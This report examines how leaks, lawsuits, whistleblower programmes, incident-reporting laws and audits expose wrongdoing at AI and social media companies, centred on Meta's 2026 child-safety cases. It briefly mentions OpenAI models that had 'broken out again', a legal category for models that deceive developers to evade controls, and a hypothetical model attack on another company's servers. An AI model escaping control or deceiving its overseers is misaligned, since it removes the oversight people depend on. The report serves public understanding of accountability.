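In March 2026, after a six-week trial, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

Internal documents played a large part in the trial, but the ones Gioino described concerned child exploitation on Meta's social platforms, not chatbots. In one, employees estimated that encrypting Facebook Messenger by default would affect Meta's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. In another, a researcher had warned of as many as 500,000 cases of child exploitation a day across Facebook and Instagram.

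A judge then had to decide what Meta must change. The state asked for stronger age checks, limits on messages from adults, and a monitor, paid for by Meta, who could inspect its internal systems and receive confidential reports from its employees. Insiders could then report problems to someone outside the company who already had the authority to investigate them. Meta called the state's demands "technically impractical" and said it might have to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico. Torrez dismissed this as a "PR stunt".

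On August 6, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a programme to address the harm to young people's mental health (Lopez, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, 2026). He had found that Meta contributed to a public nuisance, a legal category more often used for problems such as pollution, and he compared its platforms to factories (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). With the verdict, the order brought the total to $942 million.

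The order also covers chatbots. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), Torrez says that his state secured "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". Of the court outcomes, this comes closest to the leaked rule, but it applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said that it will appeal.

### The national settlement

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office put the minimum payment at $12.2 billion in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The payment could rise to $17.1 billion if other companies, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, accept similar terms. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Texas settled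 separately for more than $1 billion, which is why some headlines gave a total of $18 billion.

Even the full $17.1 billion is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the company has ten years to pay it. The changes to Facebook and Instagram may matter more. They include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and stronger age checks. Minnesota called the daily limit a "hard cap", but the California Attorney General's Office explained in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) that a parent can lift it.

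None of the main terms the two offices listed mentions chatbots, and Torrez complained that the settlement lacked New Mexico's ban. However, two of the terms could help future whistleblowers. An independent auditor will have wide access to information at Meta and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta also must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If another internal document contradicted what Meta had told parents about one of those features, it could be evidence that the company had broken a court order.

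The settlement also limited what the public could learn, because it ended a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, before Zuckerberg could testify. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that he had been expected to do so. Jurors had already heard from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, who said that the company consistently put profits before safety. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026), evidence at the trial showed that only 1.8% of teenagers had at one point used a feature that encouraged them to take a break, a figure Meta had not disclosed. The centre is a law firm that sues Meta on behalf of families, so it has an interest in emphasising such evidence.

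Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement leaves private lawsuits alone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same afternoon, according to Net Influencer's *Meta to Pay Up to $16.7B in Child Safety Settlement*, which cites CNBC. (The lower figure in that headline probably leaves out $459.3 million for older claims about Facebook users' data, including the data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.)

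In a separate New Mexico judgment in October 2026, a different judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that jurors had counted 43,899,720 violations. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it.

| Outcome in 2026 | Amount | Does it cover chatbots? |
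|---|---|---|
| New Mexico child safety verdict, March | $375 million | Accounts of the verdict describe harm on social media |
| New Mexico public nuisance order, August | $567 million | Yes; Torrez says it bans romantic and sexualised interactions with minors |
| Settlement with 47 states and others, August | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion | Not in the main terms the states announced |
| New Mexico privacy judgment, October | $25 billion | No |

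### What the leak changed

The leak clearly caused Meta's first edits and Hawley's investigation, which he opened the day after the report and based on it. It almost as clearly caused the temporary restrictions that Meta announced about two weeks later, since they covered the subject of the leaked rule.

The leak probably hastened the parental controls that Meta announced in October 2025. Meta's leaders had refused staff requests for them in March 2024. In the months before the announcement, the Journal and Reuters published their stories, senators and attorneys general wrote to the company, and the FTC ordered it to answer questions. The leak contributed to much of that pressure, but the rest might have led Meta to add the controls a little later anyway.

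The leak had less to do with Meta's suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters. Character.AI announced in October 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. There had been no comparable leak of its rules. Meta faced similar public concern and was about to go on trial, so it might well have suspended teenagers' access even without the leak.

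The New Mexico verdict and the national settlement would almost certainly have come without the leak. The states sued in 2023, two years before Reuters saw the rulebook, and their cases mainly concerned social media. It is less certain that the New Mexico order would have come without it. The order's ban on romantic chatbots closely matches the leaked rule, but the state already had Meta's emails on the subject. When Gioino described the changes the state was seeking in April, she did not mention such a ban. The state may have added it later, or she may have left it out of a long list.

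An earlier leak is much more likely to have contributed to the national settlement. The states opened a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the Journal began publishing stories based on Frances Haugen's documents. But 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook that May to abandon its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen's disclosure probably made the investigation more urgent and showed the states which research to ask for. Even so, the states didn't sue until October 2023, and they settled in August 2026, almost five years after the first stories.

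The chatbot leak may yet have larger effects of the same kind. Torrez was drafting state legislation on chatbots in August 2026, and MLex's *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* predicted that attorneys general would put more pressure on chatbot companies. If lawsuits follow, the leaked rulebook would be an obvious document to request.

### Leaks and discovery compared

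The Meta case allows an unusually direct comparison between a leak and a lawsuit, because each exposed part of the company's decisions about the same chatbots.

| | Leak | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Meta removed the worst passages within days of Reuters' questions | The emails became public 25 months after New Mexico sued |
| Completeness | One version of one document, with no published date | Messages from several people over three months, but only those the state chose to file |
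| Authentication | Reuters needed Meta to confirm that the document was genuine | Meta supplied the messages itself |
| Risk to individuals | The source could lose a job or face a lawsuit | Nobody had to break a confidentiality agreement, but the filing named staff who had not chosen to speak publicly |

The leak's speed advantage is smaller when measured from the first warning. Sinha objected to romantic characters in January 2024, about nineteen months before Reuters published the rules. A leak is fast only after an insider decides to take the risk, and many insiders never do.

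Discovery produced better evidence than the rulebook of how Meta reached its decisions. The rulebook showed what the company allowed and which departments had approved it, but not any objections to it. The emails revealed the arguments, although none of the messages Reuters described contains the rule itself. Readers need both sources to see that senior safety staff had warned against romantic chatbots before Meta adopted a rule allowing them to flirt with children.

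Both methods can be criticized for cherry-picking, since a source copies what seems most damning and a plaintiff's lawyers file what helps their case. But in court, unlike in a newspaper, if one side presents part of a document, the other can generally insist that the rest be considered in fairness. Meta also had its own copies of everything it handed over, so it could answer a misleading selection by filing the messages that put it in context. After a leak, the source may not have access to such messages, and the company may prefer not to publish them.

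Discovery carries much less legal risk for employees than leaking does, but some will still dislike it. The emails reflect rather well on Sinha, Davis and Clegg, but a colleague who had dismissed their concerns in a hasty message would have been just as exposed and looked worse. Like leaks, discovery may also discourage staff from putting things in writing.

A leaked document also helps lawyers obtain documents from the company. They can ask only for what they can describe, and the leak gives them titles, dates and team names. They can then get an official copy, which avoids an argument about whether the leaked one is real.

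An insider may be able to provide the same help without leaking anything. If a state is already investigating her company, she can get legal advice and then tell the attorney general's office that a document exists, what it is called and which team keeps it. The office can then demand the document from the company, so she would not have to copy it.

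## How often disclosure changes anything

Haugen's slides and Meta's rulebook are famous partly because something happened after they came out. They are a poor guide to what usually follows a disclosure, because the public rarely hears about reports that managers ignore or quietly act on.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design a whistleblower programme for the AI industry. They drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

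The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading about each case, mostly in interviews and press reports. They then filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how the person reported it. Where the evidence didn't settle a question, they marked the answer as unclear, so many of their results are ranges. They got the lower figure by counting every unclear case as a "no" and the higher figure by counting every unclear case as a "yes".

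| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral concern was a motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge was a motive | At least 33% |
| Money was a motive | 27% |
| First report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjustly dismissed | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
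| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The first two rows add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of these people had both a moral motive and a grudge. A company that proves its accuser has a grudge hasn't shown that she is insincere, let alone wrong. Motives are hard to judge from interviews because whistleblowers like to sound principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts and looking at colleagues who had stayed silent.

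At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. But in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models.

At least 67% of the organisations had a whistleblower before the case in the sample, and at least 53% had another one later. This could be because disclosure seldom reforms an organisation, or because most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees. One that large will probably produce several whistleblowers over the decades even if it deals properly with each complaint.

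### What famous cases leave out

We can't tell from Beri and Baker's study how often disclosure works, because they included only people whose reports succeeded. They acknowledge this and would have liked to add failed reports and unreported cases, but these often never become public.

Fame probably distorts the other figures too. An engineer who persuades her manager to have someone check the logs before Monday's test won't appear on Wikipedia's list of whistleblowers, but she might if the company fires her and she sues. The sample may exaggerate how often people suffer for speaking up. It almost certainly understates how many stay anonymous, since reporters find it easier to write about someone with a name. With only 30 cases, chance could easily move the retaliation figure by 15 percentage points in either direction.

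The researchers end with ten recommendations for a central AI whistleblower office. Whistleblowers would receive a large share of any penalty, and penalties would be high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. The office would accept anonymous tips and protect its own systems from hackers. Employers could not retaliate, and people facing threats of violence could enter witness protection. The other four recommendations may matter more: publicity and training, enough staff to read the tips, public backing from officials and industry leaders, and advisers who can tell employees whether they have reasonable cause to report. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

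The 30 cases support some of this advice better than the rest. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards comes mainly from economic theory and experiments.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

A better method is to start with the wrongdoing and ask who revealed it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, did this for 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with 17% of detections and the media with 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, even though finding fraud was part of the auditors' and the SEC's job. These shares understate what insiders contribute, because a journalist who breaks a story often has a source in the company.

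Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That result is worse than anything in Beri and Baker's table, though the 82% figure covers only named employees in fraud cases.

Their sample contains only frauds that somebody caught. In a later study, the same economists looked at former clients of Arthur Andersen, who came under unusually close scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed. From the extra frauds this scrutiny exposed, they estimated that only about a third of frauds at large public companies normally come to light.

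The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studies fraud, mostly by people stealing from their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases in its 2024 report, and about half of those tips came from employees. Companies want to know when someone is stealing from them, so this is close to the best case for internal reporting. An AI company has much less reason to welcome a report that its next product is too dangerous to release.

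### What happens to ordinary tips

The SEC pays people for tips, so its figures include thousands of reports that never became famous. To qualify for payment, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The whistleblowers in a case share 10% to 30% of the money.

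The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, according to *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* by Phillips and Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The firm's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers* reports that the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people that year, down from more than $255 million to 47 people the year before, when two recipients split about $98 million.

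In 2025, the SEC gave an award to one person for roughly every 560 tips. This ratio doesn't measure how often tips succeed, because awards often come years after the tip, some people send many tips, and a report can stop a fraud without leading to a penalty large enough for an award. Still, someone who reports to the SEC should probably expect no visible result.

SEC whistleblower awards more than doubled in fiscal year 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). That year, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. Awards can rise while enforcement falls because the SEC pays them on cases it has already won. If enforcement stays low, there will eventually be less money to share with whistleblowers.

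### Would rewards help?

Here is a hypothetical example. The New Mexico child safety verdict carried a penalty of $375 million. Suppose that one insider's report had led to the case, and that the SEC's percentages applied to it. She would receive between $37.5 million and $112.5 million. (In reality the SEC's programme doesn't cover state consumer cases, and a similar programme would pay nothing until Meta had lost its appeal and paid the penalty.)

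Even the lower figure is about 67 years' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. It would compensate someone who could never work in the industry again, which court-ordered back pay may not do. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more than 30% if penalties are low, because they give up well-paid careers in a small field where people know each other.

Dyck and colleagues found some evidence that paying whistleblowers works. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers, and this often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. That gap is large, although health care differs from other industries in many other ways. They found no sign that frivolous lawsuits were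 more common in health care.

The hypothetical also shows why a reward might tempt someone to wait. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, so if the insider had stayed quiet while more children were harmed, each further violation would have added between $500 and $1,500 to her award. The SEC's rules reduce this temptation. The agency can cut an award for unreasonable delay, and since it pays only for original information, anyone who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague. An employee who reports internally first has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be credited with the date of her internal report.

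Opportunists may also send in false or exaggerated claims. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, since companies have little reason to obey the law if they expect to be fined whether or not they do. They are right about fines, but investigating a false report can still be expensive. A large reward could also make colleagues more guarded with each other when they should be arguing openly about a risk. And between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in the sample had taken part in the wrongdoing, so a programme would sometimes have to decide whether to pay them.

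The more serious problem for AI is that a reward set as a share of the penalty would be small when the penalty is small. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, and 30% of that is $300,000, little more than half a year's pay for the same engineer. Under the SEC's rule, a whistleblower would get nothing for a single violation, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million. People who expose a danger that breaks no law, such as a chatbot rule that permits false claims about cancer treatment, would also get nothing. Rewards would therefore do most for people who report breaches of consumer and securities law, where penalties can be very large, and least for those who warn about new dangers.

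### Publishing the rules

Insiders would have less to leak if companies published more. Meta kept its content standards confidential, but OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its general-access Claude models. The two published documents describe how each company wants its models to behave, whereas Meta's standards set the minimum that its staff should accept.

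Outside tests are much more informative when a company publishes its chatbot's rules. The Journal's testers couldn't check a romantic reply against Meta's rules, but a tester who gets a forbidden answer from ChatGPT can quote the rule it breaks. Companies also have to defend the rules they publish, so Meta would probably not publish its example about a shirtless eight-year-old.

But staff may use different rules from the published ones, just as Meta's rulebook departed from its general policy on children. An insider at OpenAI or Anthropic could reveal that contractors grade replies by different instructions, or that the company trains a specialised model to other standards. She might also know that the model often broke a rule in testing and that executives released it anyway. Outsiders could discover for themselves that the model breaks the rule, but not that executives knew when they released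 it.

### Reporting incidents

Several laws now require frontier developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The table gives the deadlines from METR's guide to these laws. Illinois' SB 315 is a new law that closely resembles California's SB 53.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
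| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it, so it helps little if nobody is watching. OpenAI's staff, for example, learned from Hugging Face that their models had broken out again. An insider who knows that nobody reads the test logs can reveal the danger before there is an incident to report.

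The company also decides how to classify what it finds. SB 53's main incident categories involve death, injury, catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. An attack on another company's servers that hurt nobody might not fit any of them. Staff often know about near misses and arguments over whether an event was serious enough to report.

OpenAI's record gives some reason to doubt that companies will volunteer such information. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Mandatory reporting deadlines should help, but the reports go to government offices, so the public may still depend on leaks to learn about them.

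### Safety frameworks and audits

SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. From January 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The Illinois audit checks only whether the company followed the required procedures. METR points out that the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. An insider could explain why the framework is weak, perhaps because managers removed a test they expected the next model to fail, or because staff completed the risk assessment after the decision to launch. The auditor might see a complete set of documents in either case.

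Illinois may also give such a person unusual protection. SB 315 amends the state's whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the Act, and it does not list who may receive the disclosure. METR thinks this might cover disclosures to the press, although no court has had a chance to decide.

### Outside evaluators

The outside evaluators described in the EU code of practice can examine models directly. Developers that sign the code should engage them for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. They should also do so at least every six months for their most capable models. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release and, where security allows, access to versions with few safeguards. Meta hasn't signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

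Evaluators depend on the company for access. An employee may know that the company tested a dangerous ability without telling the evaluators, or changed the model after they finished. Evaluators can ask about both, but they need someone willing to answer, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made such people harder to find.

Evaluators who work for a government can come under pressure too. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported in November that the White House's influence over the US government's AI safety centre was raising concerns about the centre's independence. Officials at the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on unnamed sources, so in this case the public depended on insiders to find out about a threat to the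 outside evaluators.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

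Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to some dates. By December 31, they are to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls and aim for the board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

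This is still better than having no auditor. A board committee that receives an outsider's findings directly will find it harder to claim ignorance, and the dates let people see whether the companies have kept their promises. But Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to risks it already handles well.

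None of the accord's four layers gives ordinary employees a channel for raising concerns, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the auditor judged a model unsafe to release in a first draft but recommended further monitoring in the final version, the auditor's staff and the employees who had asked for the change would be the most likely to know.
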